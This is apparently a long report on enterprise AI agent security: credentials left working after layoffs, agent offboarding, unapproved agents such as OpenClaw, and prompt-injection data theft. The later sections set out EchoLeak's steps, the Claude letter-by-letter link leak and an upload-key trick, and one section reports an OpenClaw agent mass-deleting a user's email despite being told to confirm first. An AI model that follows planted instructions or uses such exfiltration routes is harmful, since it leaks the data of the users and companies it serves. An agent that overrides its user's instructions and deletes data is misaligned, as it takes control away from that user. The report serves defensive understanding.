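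The database key will probably keep working, because the database checks the key itself and doesn't look up its creator in Entra. Rules vary at other kinds of service. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal key for the company's models stops working when an administrator removes its user from the organisation, while keys that belong to a workspace or a service account continue to work. Deepgram's *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys* describes a stricter rule, under which the speech-technology company disables every key a removed user created. Even then, somebody has to remove the analyst from the service itself, which may be a separate step from disabling her Entra account.

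The shared service account keeps working because it was never assigned to her. The company has to change the password to shut her out, then update everything else that uses it. If she kept a copy of the password or the database key, she could also use it without the agent, much as Muneeb Akhter used the one account his employer had left open.

By the next morning, the agent can probably still read the database and write to the team folder but can't send email. An ordinary script would most likely stop when the email failed, but an agent might look for another way to deliver the report, such as leaving it in the folder, where more people can open it.

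### What else stays behind

Scheduled work can continue after the person who set it up leaves. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, a "flow" can run at set times and has one or more owners. According to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a flow without a valid owner can fail if its connections depend on the departed person's account. A flow that uses other credentials can keep running.

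Some agents appear to be retired when they are not. In Microsoft's system, an agent can have both a user account, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams, and an underlying identity that obtains its tokens. If an administrator turns off only the account, colleagues no longer see the agent, but it can still act. Rencore, which sells software for governing such systems, calls an agent in this state "half-decommissioned".

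When a company removes someone from its Claude plan, their account and data also remain until an owner asks for deletion, according to Anthropic. Keeping the data can help with a handover or an investigation, but it may also expose sensitive material to new people. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a new owner with the right privilege can read all of an agent's existing transcripts. A new owner can also open any files that the previous owner uploaded to a shared agent, according to Microsoft (2025). For example, if a human resources officer built an agent that answers questions about sick leave, whoever takes it over may be able to read what employees told it about their health.

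Sharing an automation doesn't necessarily change whose access it uses. Each action in a shared flow still runs through a connection that a particular person authorised, according to Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die with the person who built them*. Adding a co-owner lets a colleague edit the flow but doesn't change those connections. A team can therefore believe it has taken over the analyst's flow while every run still depends on her login.

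The departed owner's knowledge is the hardest thing to recover. The agent may have instructions to leave out two customers, or to use one of three similar-looking revenue columns, with no record of why. Deepgram suggests that teams trace an unfamiliar key by checking its name and traffic and asking colleagues what they remember. Those clues can show which system uses the key, but they won't explain why the agent needs permission to change records. A new owner who doesn't know the reason will be tempted to leave the permission in place.

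### When closing an account breaks something

Closing old access can stop something a company needs, so companies have a practical reason to leave it open. At Deepgram, removing a departed engineer also disables the keys she created for live products, and those products then fail. The company's software shows administrators a warning with the number of active keys a person has and the number of requests those keys made in the past week. Deepgram advises administrators to create new keys, update every system that used the old ones, and wait until the old keys have had no traffic for at least a week.

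That works for a service that gets calls all day, but a week without activity proves little about an agent that runs at the end of each month. A week is also too long to wait if the departing person might be hostile. In an emergency, Deepgram advises removing the person at once, replacing the most important keys first, and accepting some disruption.

A layoff makes a careful handover especially difficult. The company can't easily ask the analyst which systems use her key without revealing that she is about to lose her job. If it waits until afterwards, she has little reason to help. Her manager then has to choose between an outage that everyone will notice and a security risk that may never cause harm.

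Many companies seem to put off changing credentials even when nobody is leaving. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 92% of firms don't replace machine credentials every 90 days, according to SC Media's *Survey* article, which describes many teams as paralysed by fear. In Baron's survey, a third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, which looks more like neglect than fear.

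Deepgram recommends creating keys for live products under a service account, so that one person's departure doesn't break them. This prevents the outage but creates the same kind of access that outlived the analyst's account at 17:00. A company can reduce both risks by giving the agent an account that survives departures, naming a person responsible for the agent, and naming a new one whenever that person leaves.

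### Agents that replace staff

When an agent replaces several employees, it may receive all of their permissions. Suppose one clerk adds suppliers to a payment system, another approves invoices and a third releases the money. If an agent takes over all three jobs, a single error or planted instruction could lead it to create and pay a false supplier, which none of the clerks could have done alone. The company would also have lost the people most likely to notice that the supplier looked wrong.

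In Baron's survey, 52% of respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access originally meant for a person or another system. The survey doesn't show how often this happens after a layoff. A company could keep the old separation of duties by using several agents with different permissions, or by leaving payment approval with a person. That person needs enough knowledge of the suppliers to refuse a bad payment, and enough time to check.

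The evidence that employers regret some AI layoffs is better. CERIAS's *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a blog post from Purdue University's information security centre, collects several surveys. Careerminds, which helps companies manage layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources professionals whose employers had cut staff in the previous year. Two-thirds of employers that had cut jobs for AI were already rehiring for them. Of those, about 31% had spent more on bringing the roles back than the cuts had saved, and 42% had broken even. In a survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning software company, 55% of firms that had made people redundant because of AI admitted to wrong decisions. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that 32% of US hiring managers had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for the same or a similar one. All three companies sell services connected with hiring or layoffs,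 and their questions differ too much to combine the results into one rate of regret.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre roles after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision and apologised when call volumes rose. Klarna, a payments company that had boasted of a chatbot doing the work of 700 human agents, resumed hiring people after finding that its focus on cost had lowered quality.

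Ford's experience is the closest example of losing reviewers. Its automated design and quality systems missed flaws that experienced staff would have caught, so the company brought in about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, and kept the automated systems. Ford later topped J.D. Power's initial-quality ranking of mainstream brands for the first time in sixteen years, although many factors affect a carmaker's ranking. At IBM, a similar problem developed more slowly. Its system handled about 94% of routine human resources requests, but automating that work removed the jobs in which junior staff learn to become senior. IBM now plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States.

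These surveys and company cases show employers regretting the cost, the quality of the work or the loss of expertise, but none documents a security incident. CERIAS argues that security teams face the same danger, because an experienced analyst's ability to tell a real intrusion from many false alarms resembles the judgment Ford had to pay to get back. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that a breach happened because an AI layoff removed the person who would have caught it.

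### How many organisations retire agents formally

In another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write it. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), the sponsor's own account, adds that 52% had a process for creating agents and 19% were highly confident that agents were fully retired when no longer needed.

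The gap between 52% and 21% is more persuasive than either figure alone because the same people answered both questions. It also makes sense, since whoever wants a new agent will push for its approval, while people rarely press for an old one to be removed. But a company without a formal process may still remove old agents. At a ten-person company, for example, one engineer may delete them every Friday without any written process. The survey figures also don't show how many orphaned agents exist.

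Switching off an agent in a hurry can leave its credentials working. When Baron asked how organisations cut off an agent, 49% said they disable the identity it uses and 42% said they shut down the computing environment it runs in. Shutting down the environment stops the agent, but a database key may still work for anyone who has a copy. Disabling a shared service account removes the access but can break every other program that uses the account. Retiring an agent properly therefore includes finding and cancelling each of its credentials. Palo Alto Networks recommends doing this as soon as a project ends, and archiving the activity logs before deleting the agent.

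### Named sponsors and transfers

In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents named the security team as the main owner of agents' access, 21% named developers and 19% named IT, while 9% said there was no clear owner. Microsoft now requires every agent identity in Entra to have a sponsor, a person or group that decides whether to renew, extend or remove the agent. Sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on.

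Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* also describes an automatic transfer, but warns that nobody gets an alert unless the company has set up workflows to send one, so the manager may be responsible for an agent without knowing it. Yet Microsoft also lists the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for people who move or leave, which would seem unnecessary if it always happened automatically.

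Simform, a software consultancy, takes the narrower reading that the transfer requires both that workflow task and a manager's name in the departing person's record. It says Microsoft documents no fallback if the name is missing. A company can test how its own system behaves by creating a harmless agent, giving it a test sponsor and disabling the sponsor's account.

Layoffs strain any rule that passes a departing employee's agents to their manager. A manager who loses eight analysts in one day may inherit all their agents, with nobody left to explain them, and may be about to leave too. Making a group the sponsor helps when one person leaves, but each member may assume that someone else is watching the agent.

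Microsoft has added other tools for Copilot-based agents whose creators have left. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (Microsoft, 2025) announced a way to list these agents and to block or delete some of them. Pentyala (2026) describes a newer rule that reassigns them in bulk to the previous owner's manager, but it covers only agents made with Agent Builder, a tool for customising Copilot.

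Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. It notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. The policy should catch agents that people have stopped using, but it won't catch an orphaned agent that runs every night. It could also disable a useful agent that runs once a quarter, since most quarters are slightly longer than 90 days.

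These tools would have done little about the analyst's reporting agent, which had no identity of its own and so no sponsor. More agents will have their own identities, because in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents that lacked an Entra identity to the new system.

Microsoft's instructions for these features cover setup but include no results, such as how many new sponsors reviewed an agent's permissions or whether incidents fell. A company could get rough results of its own by asking new sponsors, a month after a round of departures, what their agents do and which data those agents can read.

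## How do unapproved agents get into an organisation?

Employees bring in AI tools that nobody has approved, usually just to get their work done. This is called shadow deployment. Some of these tools can act on company systems as soon as the employee connects them, and the company can't name a sponsor for an agent it doesn't know about.

Employees often use unapproved AI at work, though most surveys measure the use of chatbots rather than agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to SUCCESS's *Why Leaders and Employees Are Afraid of AI*. These figures could include someone who once pasted an email into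 a chatbot, so they don't show how many people run an agent on company systems.

### Six routes

Many people start with a personal chatbot account. It receives whatever they paste or upload, and if they connect it to their work email or files, it can read those too. If the company pays for the same product, it can't simply block the website, and a basic web filter may not distinguish the free account from the paid one. Milburn (2026) reports in *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* that about 34% of 2,000 people surveyed by BlackFog, a security company, used free versions of AI tools that their employer had approved. Employees also keep their personal accounts when they leave. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, points out that many AI platforms let users export their conversation history to another account, so a departing employee may be able to take company information without copying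 any files.

An AI note-taker gets access by joining meetings, where it records everything people say, including information its user couldn't open in any database. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a lawsuit alleging that the note-taker Fireflies.AI "automatically joins virtual meetings" and stores the voiceprints of people who never had an account. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note-Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* reports that, in another case, a court let plaintiffs pursue their claim that the note-taking company Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. A security team might notice an extra name in the list of participants, but the recording is on someone else's servers. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) also warns about wearable recorders, some disguised as tie clips or credit cards,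 which don't appear in the participant list.

A firm that advises on pay, benefits and business risk alleges that an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app, then took trade secrets with her when she left for a competitor, according to Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes*. The complaint, filed in Colorado federal court, gives only the firm's side, and she seems to have left by choice, like the Dorsia engineer, rather than in a layoff. The allegation still illustrates a gap in offboarding, because closing an employee's company login doesn't delete recordings she keeps in a personal account with the app's provider.

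Browser extensions and AI browsers work inside sessions that the employee has already opened. An extension with broad permissions can read each page she opens after logging in, and an AI browser can also click and type there. A payroll system, for example, records the agent's clicks as hers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) lists extensions among the top five AI risks for companies and says most organisations don't notice them, though Akamai sells security products and benefits from concern about these risks.

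Coding agents run on work laptops with the developer's privileges, which can give them access to source code, the command line and any cloud keys stored on the machine. They often use MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to files or outside services. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. That figure includes approved tools, but the vendor also found servers missing from companies' central inventories. A home-made agent may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer, so an inventory of installed software won't list it. If its model also runs on the laptop, there is no outside traffic to the model for a network monitor to detect.

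Companies usually approve a low-code platform, which lets people build automations with little programming, but not everything that employees build on it. The analyst's weekly reporting agent could have started this way. It would use connections that she authorised, and the security team would see only ordinary traffic between approved services. *Your Biggest Insider Threat Is No Longer Human* (2026), by the consultancy BRG, mentions a case at an unnamed company in which employees' productivity scripts became a lasting channel for taking data out.

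AI sometimes enters an organisation through software that the organisation approved years ago. For over a decade, Google told developers that its cloud API keys were not secrets and could go in the code of a public web page. The keys mainly identified a project for billing. BRG explains that after Google introduced its Gemini models, if one team enabled Gemini on an existing project, that project's old public keys could give access to Gemini services, including uploaded files. The people who had published the keys received no warning. BRG cites an analysis that found 2,863 live keys in public view. No employee had broken a rule, and a security review done before the change would have found nothing wrong.

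### OpenClaw at work

OpenClaw is the best-documented agent to have spread through workplaces without approval. It is free and open-source, and people run it on their own computers and control it through apps such as WhatsApp. It was released in November 2025 and has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it can act without waiting for a prompt and is most useful when it has access to a person's whole digital life.

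The most widely repeated figure comes from Token Security, the vendor that sponsored the survey on retiring agents. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reports that 22% of the company's customers had employees using Clawdbot. *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) covered the finding in late January, and within days Business of Tech (2026) had misreported it as "nearly a quarter of employees". The 22% is a share of companies, so a company with one user counts as much as a company with 500. Token Security's customers also aren't a random sample of employers.

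Other security companies confirm that staff installed OpenClaw, but not how often. Bitdefender reported hundreds of agents on company machines. Yahalom writes in *OpenClaw* (2026) that Astrix warned customers about installations with serious configuration errors, some of which could have given attackers access to Salesforce, GitHub and Slack.

Balilti describes how the agent could also expose company data from a personal computer. An employee connects the agent to the company's Slack workspace, then asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack and sends the answer back through WhatsApp. This bypasses the company's data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects or blocks the movement of sensitive data. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step uses something the agent can do.

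Krebs on Security describes three incidents involving OpenClaw. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told her OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her email, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Anyone who reached a misconfigured one could read the agent's credentials and months of private messages. Attackers also compromised an update to Cline, a coding assistant, which led to OpenClaw being installed on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. A security team can therefore find an unapproved agent on a laptop whose owner never chose to install it.

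Meta banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026) lists Google and the South Korean internet company Naver alongside Meta as companies that banned it. Adversa, which sells AI security and argues against bans, gives no figures on whether use fell at any of the three.

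### Why employees don't wait for approval

One reason people bring in unapproved agents is to meet deadlines. In the BlackFog survey, 60% of respondents considered the security risks acceptable if unapproved AI helped them work faster or meet a deadline, according to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise*. Among presidents and other top executives, 69% put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 38% of junior staff. The people with the most authority to enforce a ban may therefore be the most willing to excuse someone who ignores it.

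Many teams are also told to do more work with fewer resources. Richmond Advisory Group's *The AI Efficiency Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 150 cybersecurity leaders in North America, sponsored by the security company Coalfire. Using AI to cut costs was a primary mandate for 63% of security teams, and 80% of respondents encountered unapproved AI at least weekly. The survey doesn't connect the two figures. Telling staff to use AI needn't lead them to unapproved tools if the company provides approved ones that work.

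Workers often turn to unapproved AI because their employer's approved tools are missing or inferior. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* found that Swedish doctors used unapproved AI mainly to make up for the lack of approved and accessible tools. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that nearly 40% of workers preferred outside tools for their better features. Bradford, an executive at the identity-security company SailPoint, adds in *Why employees, not threat actors, are 2026’s biggest risk* that many companies' own chatbots are still in pilot schemes and are slower than public ones.

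People may also feel they have to prove their worth by using AI. *Algorithmic anxiety* quotes an online comment from a worker who described AI use as "a mandatory metric where we could get fired for not using it" and considered the AI almost useless. A rule like that could lead someone to use a better tool of their own, or just to use the official one pointlessly.

### Does job insecurity increase unapproved use?

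The available studies don't show that job insecurity raises the use of unapproved tools, though it seems likely that someone who fears the next layoff would try any tool that makes her look faster. The closest studies mostly measure whether employees hide their use, but an employee can also hide her use of a tool that the company approved.

TechRadar's *More than a third of IT workers are using unauthorized AI* lists fear of layoffs as one reason workers use AI covertly, based on a survey by the software company Ivanti. Quinn reports that in a Cox Business poll of more than 1,000 younger workers, 47% worried that AI could replace their jobs and almost half worried about telling their employer how much they used it. Both polls rely on self-reports, and neither compares secure workers with insecure ones before and after a threat to their jobs.

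Academic studies have the same limits. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* found that fear of seeming incompetent had one of the strongest links with concealing AI use among consultants in Türkiye. It treats concealment and frequency of use as separate behaviours. *Why Hide AI Use?* lists anxiety about replacement as one of the possible conditions for silence in marketing jobs. *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does study unapproved use. Its survey of 340 employees found that poor company tools increased frustration but reduced the fear of falling behind in adopting AI, and that the two emotions had different implications for unapproved use. However, fear of falling behind is not the same as fear of dismissal.

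Using AI may also make staff more afraid of losing their jobs. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a Gallup study by Makridis, found that US workers who use AI often are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs within five years. It also found that using AI raises this anxiety, except where management is good. So even if a survey found more unapproved AI among frightened staff, the tools might have caused some of the fear.

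In *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether this anxiety affects Japanese workers' motivation, plans to quit and mental well-being, but they didn't measure unapproved AI use. In *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage*, Huang (2026) proposed an experiment on why employees break AI rules when resources are scarce, which would be closer to a test of budget pressure than of job insecurity. A company could learn more from its own network records by comparing unapproved AI use in teams facing cuts with use in similar teams that aren't, before and after the cuts are announced.

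### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

A ban can reduce the use of unapproved agents and also hide the use that remains. Suppose 40 employees use an unapproved agent, and a ban persuades 30 to stop while the other 10 move it to personal laptops. The company is much less exposed than before, but it can no longer see any of the remaining use.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some secretly used generative AI at companies that prohibited it altogether. Three participants used it on personal laptops to protect themselves. This group has unusually strong reasons to keep using AI, which can give them information that a sighted colleague gets by glancing at a screen. The study therefore can't show how many workers in general would ignore a ban.

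There is little evidence on the overall effect of bans. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, but this example doesn't show what the ban achieved. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which banning the tools leaves almost as much risk as taking no special measures, but that result depends on assumptions about how people respond, which is the point in dispute. BRG and Adversa both say that employees get round bans, but neither gives numbers.

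Comprehensive AI policies look more promising than basic ones. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by the publisher O'Reilly. Where the company had a comprehensive policy, 17% said the use of unapproved tools with sensitive data was widespread. With a basic policy the figure was 35%, about the same as with no policy. A comprehensive policy isn't necessarily a ban, and companies that write one probably also train staff and buy decent tools, which may explain some of the difference. Security staff can also report only the use they know about.

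Workplace AI policies may also affect which employees limit their use of AI. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) studied 224 people who used ChatGPT at work. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less, especially where the employer had no AI policy. This may be because a policy reassures cautious people that some uses are allowed. Everyone in the study already used ChatGPT, so the findings can't show how many people a ban would stop from starting.

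### Blocking, scanning and keeping a register

A company that bans an agent can enforce the ban by blocking the agent's network traffic on equipment the company controls. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* says most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block OpenClaw, and recommends explaining the decision to staff. Blocking works less well against agents in general, because many reach their models through shared networks that also carry unrelated services, or through intermediaries with innocuous names. A company's network controls may also miss a laptop connected to home broadband.

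A scan of the laptop itself can find more. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, pointed security teams to free scripts for finding OpenClaw. Canale and Soulis built a broader scanner for Windows that runs every hour. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because an ordinary software installer also contacts a remote service and runs commands. Their scanner therefore checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider and looks for agents' configuration files.

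A test of the new scanner on one workstation used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, and was repeated five times. Two simpler behaviour-based rules flagged every harmless program that imitated an agent. The scanner flagged none of these and detected each agent in most runs. It caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. At that rate, eight hourly scans would miss it about 4% of the time if each scan were independent, but an agent that always runs between scans could escape for weeks. The scanner also misses very short-lived agents and can't inspect an employee's personal computer.

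When the scanner finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. This gives the employee a chance to explain what the agent does, which a silent block would not. Canale and Soulis tested detection rather than people's reactions, so nobody knows how many users would stop, register the agent or just acknowledge the notice.

A register lists the agents a company knows about, ideally with their owners and permissions. Bradford proposes a live "agent ledger" that also records what each one does. The company could use it to look up a departing employee's agents before she leaves. But a register that relies on people to declare their agents will miss the ones they want to hide, so the company also needs to scan for them. It should recheck old entries too, because an agent can gain new access after its owner registers it. Neither Bradford nor BRG, which recommends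 a similar inventory, reports how much a register reduces unapproved use.

### Approved alternatives and the case for productivity

Providing a good tool removes one reason to use an unapproved one, but it doesn't guarantee that people will switch. In the 48,000-person study, 70% of employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. Argonne, a US national laboratory, gave staff an internal AI service called Argo. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) reports small but growing use of Argo. Those figures show that some people will adopt an approved tool, but not that they stopped using other tools.

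The best argument for tolerating some unapproved use is that it helps people do their jobs. The Swedish doctors were meeting a real need, and the blind developers feared becoming slower without AI. Measured gains vary with the work. Canale and Soulis cite one controlled experiment in which AI made a well-defined programming task 55.8% faster, and a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on mature code. Both studies tested tools much weaker than today's agents, so current gains are probably larger. But an agent that saves time may not need access to the whole customer database, and the employee whose time it saves doesn't bear most of the harm from a leak.

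Secrecy also limits what the employer gains. SUCCESS quotes a worker who found three teammates secretly using the same AI shortcut. Each had kept quiet to protect his job, so the team never adopted it. If one of them leaves, the company may lose a useful method it didn't know about. Asking staff to declare their tools could recover some of that knowledge, but people worried about layoffs will first want to know whether they will lose their jobs if they admit that AI does half their work.

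## How do attackers use an agent to take data out?

An attacker can take data out through a company's agent by planting instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger. An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials and use them directly. Both methods can work even if the company approved the agent, since approved agents also read outside email and have credentials that can be stolen.

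### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection gets its name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types something that looks like part of a command, the database may run it. Programmers have long been able to prevent this reliably by sending the command first, with a blank where the visitor's text will go. The database works out what the command does before it receives the text, which can then only fill the blank.

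A language model has no equivalent of the blank. Software turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers, and the model uses the sequence to predict the next token. Developers add markers to show where the user's request ends and a document begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned from examples to treat the text on either side differently, and a learned habit can fail on wording that the examples didn't cover. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". (Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection".)

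Better markers wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. The clerk who uses an agent to chase invoices might tell it to handle whatever a customer asks for. The customer's email then contains legitimate instructions, and the agent, unlike a database, has to judge which of them the clerk would want it to follow. It can send the customer a copy of their own invoice, for example, but shouldn't send them anyone else's.

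Goal hijacking can start with a small addition to the task, such as planted text describing an extra check that the agent supposedly has to complete before it can send a reminder. If the model follows this text, it writes a tool call for the check, and the result goes into the context. There it looks like a half-finished part of the agent's own work, which makes the agent more likely to take the next step. The agent may still send the reminders, so the clerk sees nothing wrong.

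The user is usually the victim of an indirect prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to make the model break its own rules. Willison says developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

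The invoice agent meets all three conditions. It searches the finance system, opens customers' emails and sends replies. Suppose one of those emails contains a hidden request for the full customer list. If the agent can't search the finance system, it has no list to send. If it never opens customers' emails, it never reads the request. If it can only save drafts for the clerk to check, the list stays inside the company unless the clerk sends it. Each restriction stops the agent from sending the list, but also takes away something the clerk wanted it to do.

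Cutting off an agent's outbound channel prevents data theft but not every kind of harm. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that ChatGPT can make. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports OpenAI's warning that planted text can still reach ChatGPT and affect the accuracy of its answers. An agent with no outbound channel could also delete records if it has permission.

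It can be hard to tell whether a condition is absent. A finance system that looks trusted may contain text that customers can write, such as payment references. Outward channels are even easier to miss. A web address can carry extra text after the page name, and the server that receives the request can record it. If an agent requests an address with a customer's name in that text, it has sent the name to whoever runs the server, even if the server returns only a picture. A search tool, an image preview or a link for the user to click can therefore all carry data out.

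Sometimes a single connector supplies all three conditions. The official connector for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, let an agent read problem reports that any outsider could file on a public project. The agent could also read private code and propose public changes containing it. In other cases, the user creates the combination by connecting a tool that reads private files and another that browses the web. Willison points out that the makers of the separate tools can't protect against that.

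By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Their makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. That stops data from leaving by that route, but the model can still follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

### EchoLeak, from email to outbound request

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had to get past several protections. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack, which worked roughly as follows:

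1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a filter to detect prompt injections, but the wording got past it. The employee didn't have to open the email.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email, which entered the context alongside the company's private information.
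3. The model followed the planted instructions. It picked out sensitive information from the context and wrote it into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the instructions made the model use a link format that the removal step missed. They also made it present the address as an image, which the employee's browser would load automatically.
5. The browser would load images only from approved addresses. The attackers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch another address on request. It passed the request on to the attacker's server, with the stolen data inside.

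*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler version in which the data leaves when the user clicks a link. Using an image instead removed the need for a click. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that would bring up the attacker's email, but the attacker could send several emails on different subjects and wait.

Only one of the three protections was designed to recognise an attack. The other two restricted the outward channel, and both had gaps that their designers missed. For example, the designers of the approved-address list assumed that a Microsoft service wouldn't pass data to a stranger. A company that relies on removing the outward channel has to check what each approved service can do, as well as who owns it.

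Removing either of the other two conditions would have made Copilot less useful. If Microsoft had stopped Copilot from using outsiders' emails and internal documents in the same answer, for example, Copilot couldn't have compared a supplier's offer with last year's contract.

### Three cases from 2026

In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could leak files through the user's own inbox. Willison reports that the agent could email its user without asking for approval. An email could leak data even if it went only to the data's owner, because it could contain images stored on an outside website, and opening it made the user's software request them. Microsoft's file storage service could also create download links that needed no login. If planted text made the agent put such a link inside an image address, the attacker could collect the link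 from the website's records and download the file.

A July 2026 attack on Anthropic's Claude chatbot got around a stricter rule. Claude's browsing tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had found, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from telling the model to make up an address containing private data. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a website with a separate link for each letter and gave the model a reason to spell out the user's name by following them. The order of the requests revealed the name, even though no single address contained it. The test also extracted the user's home city and employer.

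Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. The original rule had worked as written, but an attacker who writes the list of permitted links can learn something from each link the agent chooses. If the list has 26 links, for example, each choice can reveal one letter.

In January, the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could also leak data through an approved address. The agent could contact only a short list of websites, but the list included Anthropic's own service. Planted text gave the agent the attacker's key to that service, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there. All three cases were demonstrations by researchers, and none is evidence of a theft from a real company.

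### A test on 28 models

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a hostile web page could make an agent leak a secret. The agent could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's internal documents, which contained a secret about "Project Alpha". The researchers asked it to summarise a blog post made from part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence. The post also contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the secret, add it to a web address and request that address. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

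They wrote the hidden instructions in 89 ways and tested each in 12 versions, one original and 11 altered, so each model faced 1,068 attacks. Some alterations rephrased or shortened the text, and one translated it into Hindi. Others encoded it, replaced words with emojis or inserted invisible characters.

Leak rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attacks, Inception's Mercury in 29.1%, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model in 28.3%. Two of Meta's Llama 4 models leaked it in 14.8% and 10.1% of attacks, and every other model was below 10%. Fifteen of the 28 models were below 2%, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. Since each model faced the same number of attacks, Grok 4 alone accounts for about a third of all the leaks. An average across the models would therefore be a poor guide to how often any one of them leaks.

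Larger models weren't consistently safer. The 405-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked data in 0.1% of attacks, compared with 6.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 leaked data in 28.3% of attacks, compared with 8.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Rall and colleagues suspect that a developer's safety training matters more than model size.

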